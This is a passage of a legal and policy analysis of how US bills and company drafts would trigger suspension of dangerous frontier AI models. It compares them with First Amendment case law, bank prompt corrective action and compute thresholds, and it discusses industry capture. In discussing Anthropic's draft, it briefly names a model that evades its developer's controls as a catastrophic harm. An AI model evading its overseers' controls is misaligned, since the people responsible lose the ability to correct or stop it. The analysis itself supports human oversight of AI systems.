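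In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a newspaper challenged an Ohio town's rules for newspaper boxes on its pavements. The mayor could refuse the annual permits or attach any conditions he considered necessary and reasonable. The Court let the newspaper sue without first applying for a permit, because a publisher that needs the mayor's approval every year may soften its coverage to keep his favour, and there would be no refusal to show that it had done so. A developer that needs a licence for each new model could be in a similar position.

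Clear standards sometimes need procedural safeguards as well. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner challenged a law that let state censors ban a film and left him to fight the decision in court. The Supreme Court held that the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the censor must prove its case, and that the court must decide promptly.

The Court has since limited *Freedman*. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it held that a city did not need these procedures for permits to hold large events in its parks, because the permits did not depend on what people said there. The city still needed adequate standards for its decisions.

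This applies to AI only if releasing a model is speech. The best-known precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a mathematics student. In the 1990s the US government treated such programs as weapons and required a licence to export them, including by posting them online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges ruled two to one that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, can be speech, and that the licensing rules failed the *Freedman* test.

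*Bernstein* is famous but offers limited support, because the court withdrew the panel's opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but reasoned that the order targeted what the program did.

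The network attacker's weights are at least 400 billion numbers that nobody can read as an argument or explanation. The *Bernstein* panel declined to say whether its reasoning covered object code, the machine-readable version of a program. Weights seem closer to object code than to source code. A developer could reply that researchers publish weights, like source code, so that others can study and change them.

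The argument also depends on how the company uses the model. Publishing the weights with a paper looks most like speech. Selling access to the model does not communicate the weights to anyone, although the company could claim that the model's answers are speech. A federal trial judge was not prepared to accept that claim at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a chatbot. An order barring staff from using the model to attack outside networks would restrict very little that anyone would call speech.

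A suspension based on a model's attack success rate is therefore fairly defensible, because it depends on what the model does. A rule against models that spread political disinformation would be much harder to defend. But the courts have not settled the question, so a drafter would be prudent to include definite standards and fast review.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act gives the Secretary of Commerce more freedom than any other part of the bill does. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model in two stages. A provisional order requires only a "preliminary determination" that there is an imminent catastrophic risk, and the Secretary can issue it without a technical assessment. A final order requires a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons.

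A "present or impending" catastrophic risk, read literally, is one where the *risk* is close, even if the disaster is not. If there is a material chance that a gang will use the network attacker to cause a catastrophe two years from now, that chance exists today. Almost any model with a catastrophic risk would then qualify, and "imminent" would add nothing. Courts try to give every word in a law some effect, so a judge might well reject this reading. Congress could settle the matter by requiring a substantial chance that the harm will begin within, for example, 90 days.

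Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must notify the developer and give it a chance to respond and to fix the problem. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must explain why in writing and offer the chance to fix the problem promptly afterwards. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.

The bill's deadlines give this timeline, with day 0 as the day the developer receives the provisional order:

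| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The model's suspension begins |
| 3 | Deadline for sending a copy of the order to four congressional committees |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 11 | First day for a final order if the developer has not requested a hearing |
| 40 | Decision due if the developer requested a hearing on day 10 |
| 44 | Last safe day for a final order |
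| 45 | The provisional order lapses |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary has renewed it |

The developer cannot bring an ordinary legal challenge until the Secretary issues a final order. If it does not ask for a hearing, it can bring the challenge on day 11 at the earliest. If it asks for one immediately, the Secretary could in theory hold it and issue the final order within a day or two. But nothing requires the Secretary to move that fast, and the developer may have to wait until about day 44.

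If a developer requests a hearing on day 0, the Secretary must decide by day 30, and the provisional order lapses seven days after the decision. This moves the latest day for a final order, and so for access to a court, from day 44 to day 36. A developer that skips the hearing might reach court sooner, but it would lose the chance to see the information behind the order.

If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse, a court never hears an ordinary challenge to it, so the developer could lose 45 days of sales because of a misreading of the law that no judge corrects. The Secretary cannot repeat the order on the same facts, which limits the damage, but could issue another on "materially different" facts. Those may arise often when a model changes quickly.

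As an exception to the usual process, a developer can go to court at once to claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The exception may not cover a narrower claim that one order violates the developer's freedom of speech, because it mentions only the section itself and the Secretary's "structure or authority".

The hearing is held within the Commerce Department, before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define "adequate". After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within ten days. The judge may overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, much the same standard that Collyer applied to MetLife's designation. The suspension continues during the case unless the judge pauses it.

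A final order lasts for up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times. Each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts, and the developer can challenge it in court. A final order from day 44 with three full renewals would keep the model suspended until day 404.

A developer that disobeys an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys one could go to prison for up to ten years. The developer also could not disobey first and challenge the order's validity later, as Shuttlesworth did, because the bill forbids a court enforcing a final order from re-examining whether the order was valid.

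Orders also cover modified versions of the suspended model, and models that someone bound by the order later trains largely on the suspended model's outputs. If the company distilled its network attacker a week after the order, the small copy would normally be suspended too. The order would not automatically cover a copy distilled a week before it, and the Secretary could not suspend that copy separately, because at 9.2 × 10^24 operations it is too small to count as a frontier model.

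If a court treated a model's release as fully protected speech, section 8 would be vulnerable under *Freedman*, because the government never has to go to court to keep the model off the market and the developer may have to wait more than six weeks before it can sue. An order that restricts only internal use would be much safer from this challenge.

### Anthropic's draft and the Senate's

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026 would require a judge's approval to suspend a model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for a suspension, and no other part of the federal government could suspend a model. In June, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

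The judge could act only on a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's draft would apparently not cover a model that gave a terrorist good instructions for making nerve gas, however many people the gas could kill.

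The framework behind the draft covers a company training very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It therefore covers a company with no sales if its research budget is large enough, while the FRONTIER Act leaves such a company in its lowest tier.

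Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, according to Reuters. An evaluator who discovered the network attacker's abilities in the first week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the verifier determines that the danger exists. Adding "or of finding the risk, if earlier" to Anthropic's draft would rule out that delay.

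Anthropic's draft fits *Freedman* well, because the government has to persuade a judge before it can stop anything. The government risks acting too late, however. Federal judges can grant a temporary order within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side, but a judge who doesn't understand the test results may want to hear from experts first. The requirement also doesn't address dangers that the department fails to notice or chooses not to pursue.

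Senate negotiators considered a less specific standard in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* describes a "duty of care" that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators also wanted to let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court. They had not decided how much power to give the government.

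Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, and send government auditors to test its products. It was not clear what would count as "reasonable". *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators were also divided over who should run the safety tests.

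Developers can't avoid a duty of care by staying just below a threshold, and the duty can cover a danger that nobody listed. But it leaves much of the decision about what is reasonable until later. The developer of the network attacker might consider a limited release to hospitals reasonable. An auditor might disagree a month later, and a judge might disagree with both after an attack, when the danger looks obvious. Given this uncertainty, a cautious company would withhold useful models, while a bold one would release a dangerous model and hope to persuade the judge. Published examples of reasonable precautions would help with both problems.

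The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he and the Democrats did not yet agree on a bill. In November he still hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

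### When to act before a judge decides

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act before a judge reviews the decision, while Anthropic's draft has the judge decide first. Which order is better depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how fast the court works.

Let p be the chance that the danger is real. Suppose that a real danger has a 1% chance of causing a $30 billion disaster on each day the model remains available. If a judge takes five days to stop it, the wait has an expected cost of:

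p × 5 × 0.01 × $30 billion = p × $1.5 billion

If the Secretary acts at once and is wrong, the public loses the model's benefits until a court can correct the mistake. At $5 million a day for 44 days, the expected cost is:

(1 − p) × 44 × $5 million = (1 − p) × $220 million

Acting first has a lower expected loss when p is above about 13%. If the judge needs only one day, the threshold rises to about 42%. The comparison favors the courts because it assumes the judge always decides correctly.

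Congress could combine the two designs by letting the Secretary suspend a model for five days, after which the order would lapse unless a judge extended it. A mistaken order would then cost $25 million instead of $220 million. Acting first would be cheaper than waiting five days for a judge whenever p exceeded about 1.6%. This arrangement would also come much closer to satisfying *Freedman*.

Five days gives a judge little time to understand a new kind of danger, especially if some of the evidence is classified. The judge might let a dangerous model back on the market because the government had not finished its tests. To reduce that risk, Congress could require only substantial evidence for a first extension of a few weeks, and stronger proof for anything longer. The court could also appoint its own technical expert so that it does not rely entirely on the developer's staff or the Secretary's.

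## Keeping the trigger from going unused or out of date

An official may have clear evidence and full authority and still do nothing, though much of the argument over emergency powers concerns officials who act too readily. A threshold can also stop picking out the dangerous models while every company still obeys it, and that failure is harder to notice.

The FRONTIER Act leaves a lot of room for inaction. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Commerce "may" issue an emergency order after a verifier's warning, but has no deadline for deciding. The Secretary *must*, however, lift an order once the danger has passed. The Secretary's twice-yearly report to Congress must list the orders issued, but need not mention warnings that led to no order. The bill also stops every other federal official, including the President, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent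 catastrophic risk, even if the Secretary does nothing.

### How Congress limited forbearance in banking

Forbearance is a regulator's choice not to act even though the conditions for action have been met. American bank regulators often chose it in the 1980s, when hundreds of savings banks became insolvent. Closing a bank brings immediate losses and embarrassment, while waiting leaves some hope that it will recover.

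Waiting is expensive because an insolvent bank has little reason to be careful. Suppose a bank owes $10 million more than it owns and makes a bet with equal odds of gaining or losing $50 million. If it wins, its owners keep $40 million. If it loses, the federal fund that insures deposits must cover $60 million instead of $10 million.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet capital standards. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. The regulators had wide discretion and, GAO noted, shared a philosophy of working informally with troubled banks. GAO called for a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

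That December, Congress passed the *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991*, which introduced prompt corrective action, a system that ties mandatory steps mainly to a bank's capital rather than to unsafe practices. A bank with $100 million in assets that owes $92 million has $8 million in capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

The table gives the current ratios for national banks from *Capital measures and capital categories* in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. The first three ratios compare capital with assets weighted by risk, so a government bond counts for less than a business loan. Tier 1 is the capital best able to absorb losses, and common equity is the part of it that comes mostly from ordinary shares and past profits. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with total unweighted assets.

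| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No corrective steps |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A plan to restore capital, usually within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new lines of business |
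| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | At least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or the dismissal of managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | – | – | Closure, generally within 90 days |

There are three undercapitalised categories for banks. A bank falls into one of the upper two if any one of its capital ratios is too low, and into the lowest if its tangible equity (roughly its capital minus assets such as goodwill) is 2% of total assets or less.

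Regulators keep some choice. The statute, as published by govinfo, lists measures for significantly undercapitalised banks and requires regulators to use at least one. According to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), they must close a critically undercapitalised bank within 90 days unless its main regulator and the deposit insurer both agree not to and document their reasons. Regulators can also treat a bank as if it were one category lower because of unsafe practices, after offering it a hearing. This lets them impose restrictions earlier but not closure, because they cannot use the power to put a bank in the lowest category.

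### What happened after 2008

The rule had its first serious test in the financial crisis. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. GAO found that 270 of them failed, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 closed or merged at little or no cost to the insurance fund, and only 30 recovered. Another 25 banks failed without entering the process.

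All 270 failures cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that had bypassed the process. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. With only 25 banks that had bypassed the process, the comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also leaves out banks that held extra capital to avoid the process, an effect that officials described as one of its advantages.

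Regulators usually knew about the problems long before a bank's capital fell. They had put 82.5% of 252 failed banks on a watch list in the two years before failure, and the median bank spent 631 days there. Yet of 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no enforcement action until their last 180 days. Congress had limited regulators' freedom to hold off on acting once a bank fell below the capital thresholds, but they could still delay while it was above them.

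Capital is a lagging measure, because a bank may not record a loss until well after its borrowers get into trouble. Nearly half the banks that failed had spent two quarters or less in the undercapitalised categories. A joint review by the regulators' inspectors general, Federal Reserve OIG (2011), concluded that regulators had applied the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital had inherent limits.

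Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology companies with about $209 billion in assets, showed the same weakness in 2023. It had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap nearly as large as its shareholders' entire stake. Accounting rules kept those losses out of its capital ratios, so it still counted as well capitalised. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

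Again, supervisors had noticed trouble. The Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, found 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, but no number of them would have triggered a mandatory step.

### Borrowing from the banking rule

Making action mandatory removes one cause of delay, but the rule takes effect only once its trigger is met. GAO recommended that bank regulators consider earlier triggers, such as the share of loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. It estimated from a model that when this share was one standard deviation above average, a bank's chance of failing within a year rose from about 2.8% to 7.8%.

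That is a useful warning, but about 12 out of 13 such banks would survive the year. Closing them all would do enormous damage, while sending in examiners would cost little. Lawmakers can therefore require mild steps after an early, unreliable signal and keep severe ones for a later, more reliable one.

For the model that can break into networks, the rules could require the developer to run a fuller set of tests within 30 days of the model completing half the steps of a simulated attack. If the developer had not made a correction that a verifier asked for after 90 days, the regulator would have to order the correction or publish a reason for not doing so. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 warnings would have triggered a rule like this many times. Once the regulator found that the model had the dangerous ability, it would have to restrict the release unless a second agency agreed in writing that another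 measure would work better.

A requirement to act or explain is weaker than a requirement to act, because an official determined not to act could give the same brief explanation each time. But requiring an explanation would give Congress and the courts a decision to examine, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary could ignore a referral without leaving any public record.

The comparison with banks is imperfect. A bank can get restrictions lifted by raising capital, but a developer cannot easily remove an ability from a model. An AI rule would therefore have to lift restrictions once safeguards were good enough, even if the test score stayed high. Banks also report their capital ratios every quarter under common accounting rules, while AI developers have no agreed unit for a model's ability to attack networks, and a company facing an automatic suspension would have a strong incentive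 to dispute the test.

GAO could learn from 295 bank failures and measure the losses from each in dollars. An AI regulator would oversee perhaps ten companies and might never see a catastrophe, so it would have no comparable record for choosing a threshold. It would also have more reason than a bank regulator to hold off on enforcement. When a bank fails, another bank can often take over its accounts with little disruption to customers, whereas customers of a suspended model lose access to it. Officials may also fear that suspending a model would help a foreign rival.

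A developer can work out training compute before training begins, so, unlike bank capital, it is not a lagging measure. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute indicates a different level of capability as time passes.

### How quickly a compute threshold ages

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It improves with better training methods and data. If the compute needed for a particular ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until that ability takes a tenth as much is:

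t = ln 10 / ln g

At threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At sixfold, it takes about 1.3 years.

| Years from now | Compute needed if it falls threefold a year | Compute needed if it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The threefold rate is close to a published estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. Their range was five to 14 months, so a tenfold fall could take 1.4 to 3.9 years. They measured performance by how well models predict text, but the compute needed for a dangerous ability may fall faster or slower.

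Training the model that attacked networks took 1.06 × 10^26 operations. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold each year, a rival could do so while staying under California's threshold of 10^26 operations after about three weeks, and under the EU's threshold of 10^25 after a little over two years.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado's article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, says that Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

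*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold and 45 to 148 will exceed the 10^26 threshold. Those wide ranges make it hard to plan a regulator's staffing, although a few large companies may well train most of the models.

A fixed numerical threshold can cover more and more harmless models while missing efficient dangerous ones. Changing the number can't fix both problems, because exempting the harmless models requires raising it and covering the dangerous ones requires lowering it.

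Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends partly on what lawmakers fear. If they want to catch a particular ability, such as breaking into hospital networks, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less computing power to produce. If they mainly want to examine models more capable than any studied before, it should rise with the largest training runs. There is also a case for dropping some older abilities from the trigger, since in two years hospitals may have used similar models to fix the flaws that attackers can exploit today. That argument is weaker for biological threats, because nobody can patch the human body in the same way.

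### Who may change the number

Regulators who can change a trigger's threshold can weaken it without ignoring it. In April 2026, US bank regulators lowered a simplified capital requirement for small banks from 9% to 8% (FDIC, *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio*). A small bank that chooses this measure and stays above it counts as well capitalised for prompt corrective action (OCC, 2026). A bank with $1 billion in assets now needs just over $80 million in capital instead of $90 million. The change may be sensible, since 8% is still well above the ordinary 5% leverage requirement, but it means some banks will hold less capital.

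Bank regulators have also raised the Tier 1 ratio a bank needs to count as well capitalised, from 6% in 2011 to 8% now. An AI threshold will need changing more often than these ratios. The methods for changing it differ in who can make the change, in which direction, and in how they respond when training becomes more efficient or costs rise.

| Method | If the same ability takes less compute | If prices or computing costs rise |
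|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | The Commission can lower the threshold unless Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold needs no adjustment |
| California's annual review | Officials can recommend a lower threshold, but the legislature must pass it | Inflation brings smaller companies over the $500 million revenue threshold until the legislature raises it |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Secretary can propose a new definition, but Congress must approve it | The compute threshold needs no adjustment |
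| FRONTIER Act | The threshold stays where it is | The Commerce Department can raise the revenue and spending thresholds |
| Sunset clause alone | The old threshold applies until the law expires | Any threshold in dollars also stays the same until then |

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. This works fairly well when costs rise. Suppose a company spends $800 million on AI development over three years, nearly all of it on computing. If computing prices rise by 30%, the same work costs about $1.04 billion and the company passes the spending threshold for large developers, although its models are no more capable. The Under Secretary could correct this by raising the threshold.

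The power is much less useful when efficiency improves. Under the bill, the Under Secretary must choose the threshold that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones, taking algorithmic efficiency into account, but would have to leave it at 10^26 even if the evidence pointed to 3 × 10^25. Reviews are required only every two years, and any change takes at least 180 days to come into force. Over those two and a half years, the compute needed for a given ability would fall about 16-fold at the threefold annual rate.

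Raising the compute threshold to 10^27 would also narrow the bill's emergency power, which covers only frontier models, so the Secretary could no longer suspend the network attacker. Congress could avoid this by giving the emergency power its own threshold.

The restriction assures small developers that an official will not suddenly bring them under the law, and it leaves Congress to decide whether to cover more companies. But an official could still use the power to free companies from the rules, and might not be able to reverse a mistaken increase. Under banking law, by contrast, a regulator can add a new measure of capital by itself but needs the agreement of the other banking agencies to drop one that the statute requires.

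**Approval by a legislature** allows a change in either direction but may take years. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a new definition would take effect only through a joint resolution, Biometric Update reports. Both chambers would have to pass it and the President would normally have to sign it. In California, the Department of Technology must send the legislature recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. A yearly report gives legislators a regular occasion to act but doesn't require them to.

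**EU delegated acts** let the European Commission raise or lower the threshold, and the change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The EU AI Act lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Ansari points out that the Act has no formula for adjusting the threshold automatically, so the Commission can leave an outdated number in place. Ansari also cites a recommendation by other researchers to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. Raising it would reduce the number of models the Commission has to deal with, but would make it easier to miss efficient ones.

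**Sunset clauses** make a law expire unless legislators renew it. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme would end after seven years, while the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date. An expiry date forces a debate on whether the law still works, but it also helps anyone who prefers no law. The federal security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed in July 2023 because a senator blocked a quick vote on extending it, even though the House had voted almost unanimously for the extension.

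Seven years is also far too long to wait for an update, because at the threefold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 2,000-fold in that time.

Congress could put an expiry date on the threshold instead of the whole law. The compute figure might last 18 months and then fall to a third of its value unless the regulator set a new one and published its evidence. If the regulator did nothing, the law would cover more models after each cut. The automatic cuts could easily go too far, though. Under a formula that divides the threshold by three each year, it would reach 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. If the compute needed for the dangerous ability had only halved each year, the correct figure would be 6.3 × 10^24, and the law would cover many harmless models between the two. Covering them would matter less if crossing the threshold led only to a test.

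A regulator could set a relative threshold, such as a tenth of the compute used for the largest known training run, without forecasting efficiency. Kumar and Manning expect such a threshold to cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a regulator could plan for. But the threshold would rise whenever someone trained a larger model. After the first run above 1.06 × 10^27 operations, the law would stop covering the network attacker, even though its abilities had not changed.

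## Guarding the trigger against the regulated companies

The companies that a trigger covers have the strongest reason to argue over its threshold. They also know the most about the models and the tests. Regulators need that knowledge, but a company that supplies it can shape the rule to suit itself.

### What counts as industry capture

Industry capture occurs when a rule or its enforcement comes to favour the interests of the companies it regulates. The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in 1971, arguing that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then works mainly for its benefit, for example by keeping out competitors. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now associate it with him.

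This happens partly because a few companies have a lot at stake and everyone else has a little. Suppose a looser threshold saves each of five developers $200 million a year and costs each of 300 million people $5. The public loses $1.5 billion and the developers gain $1 billion, so the change does more harm than good. But each developer can afford a large team of lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to Congress about $5.

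Stigler presented capture as the general rule, which an article in ProMarket criticises as an overclaim. Carpenter and Moss (2013) ask for more proof. They define capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly" directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to explain what the public interest required and show that the rule moved away from it because of the industry.

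Suppose the Commerce Department raises its compute threshold to 3 × 10^26 after the developer of the network-attacking model lobbies for the change. The timing would be suspicious but prove little, because the department may have wanted to stop covering harmless models. A critic would have a much stronger case with evidence that several dangerous models fall between the old and new thresholds, and a draft showing that officials planned to keep the old one until the company objected.

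The "public interest" is open to argument. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests judging a policy against the aims of the statute that Congress passed. He also treats capture as a matter of degree. A weakly captured rule still does some good and is worth repairing, but if capture is strong, the public might be better off with a different rule or none.

### Where companies can influence a trigger

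A company can ask for something that helps it and also have a good reason for asking. The table gives examples for each part of a trigger.

| Part of the trigger | What a company might want | Why that could be reasonable | A way to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Only attacks without human help count | Engineers can tell what the law covers | List the known incidents that the wording would miss |
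| Threshold | A higher compute figure | Fewer harmless models are covered | Publish which existing models each figure covers |
| Test method | Its own test and tools | It knows the model best | Have an outsider repeat the test with other tools |
| Choice of auditor | To choose its own | The auditor must understand the model and protect secrets | Let somebody else make the choice |
| Staffing | To lend experts to the regulator, or hire its officials | The regulator is short of experts | Require a waiting period between the two jobs |

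*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

Some early evidence on how companies use these advantages comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most of the experts worked in the United States, in government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

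Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider. For example, a company might publish its own safety policy and encourage legislators to use it as the starting point for a law. Influence through academia, such as research funding, came up in 10 interviews, and companies' control over what information they release came up in 9.

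Most of the experts interviewed worried more about weak rules or none than about the heavy rules that, on Stigler's account, companies would want in order to keep rivals out. The use of AI policy to affect competition came up in only three interviews. One expert described attempts to raise the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act so that it would cover fewer models. Another thought barriers to entry hardly mattered when a training run already costs billions of dollars.

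Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. Wei and colleagues also advise against concluding that they had, because their definition of capture requires a bad outcome and legislators were still debating the rules. The interviews record what informed people believed in early 2024, before any of the state laws passed. A drafter can use them to decide where to look for influence, but not to measure how much of it succeeded.

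*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also expresses doubt that technology companies often lobby for protection from competitors. It argues that a central AI regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools, media companies and health care providers. Rules that limit AI developers' influence over a regulator could still leave it exposed to pressure from those groups.

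### What companies proposed and changed in 2026

OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026 for a federal law that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models before release. The law would also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and it would override state laws on the same risks. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The centre would develop its test methods with the companies it tests.

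OpenAI would gain a single national rule and a say in how the tests work, and it would face no official veto. The blueprint also limits "safety" to catastrophic dangers, leaving out privacy, fraud and discrimination. The institute calls that choice defensible because it covers the worst harms, and convenient because it shifts the burden from developers to the government.

Safety advocates wanted some of the same things as OpenAI's blueprint. It would make testing compulsory, which goes further than the voluntary reviews in the President's June order, and it offers developers no blanket protection from lawsuits. But the advocates disagree with OpenAI about overriding state laws. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would let a federal law displace state frontier AI laws only if it had mandatory standards, substantive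 tests and a way to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic, itself a developer, proposed such a power eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, in a framework that would let the government block or reverse deployments.

The order in which Congress enacts the blueprint's parts could matter more than OpenAI's motives. Congress can override state laws in one sentence, but the centre may need years to develop the tests. If the override came first, developers would have fewer duties until the tests were ready, even if nobody intended that. A drafter could prevent this by keeping the state laws in force until the federal tests are running.

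Company backing for two Californian bills, S.B. 813 and A.B. 1405, raises similar questions. As introduced in 2025, S.B. 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. A.B. 1405 would have set up a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

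Under S.B. 813's original design, a certificate could save a company far more in lawsuits than it costs, so the company would want a certifier that is easy to satisfy. Some safety researchers support private certification, partly because legal protection might persuade developers to accept an inspection that no law requires. ARI opposes this exchange and says that following a federal regime should not protect a company from liability. A.B. 1405 offers companies much less, mainly a more credible audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend a stronger measure, an accreditation programme for auditors.

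Anthropic's safety policy had promised a pause in development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company dropped this promise in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which freed it to keep up with its rivals. There is a serious argument for the change, since a pause by one careful developer may do little good if less careful ones carry on. That argument supports a rule that binds every developer. Many safety advocates wanted such a rule, but that doesn't mean they wanted Anthropic to drop its promise before one existed.

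Anthropic changed a company policy rather than a regulation, so this was not industry capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. The change still matters for regulation because several laws and bills require developers to follow frameworks that they write themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer that makes a major change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days after making the change, but it doesn't need anyone's approval beforehand. Any promise that legislators consider essential would therefore have to be in the Commerce Department's minimum requirements. ARI claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around safety commitments over the past two years.

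The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the September accord with President Trump, under which companies would check themselves in four layers. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent committee of its board in charge. The accord is one page long and its commitments are voluntary (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026), and it creates no new legal requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

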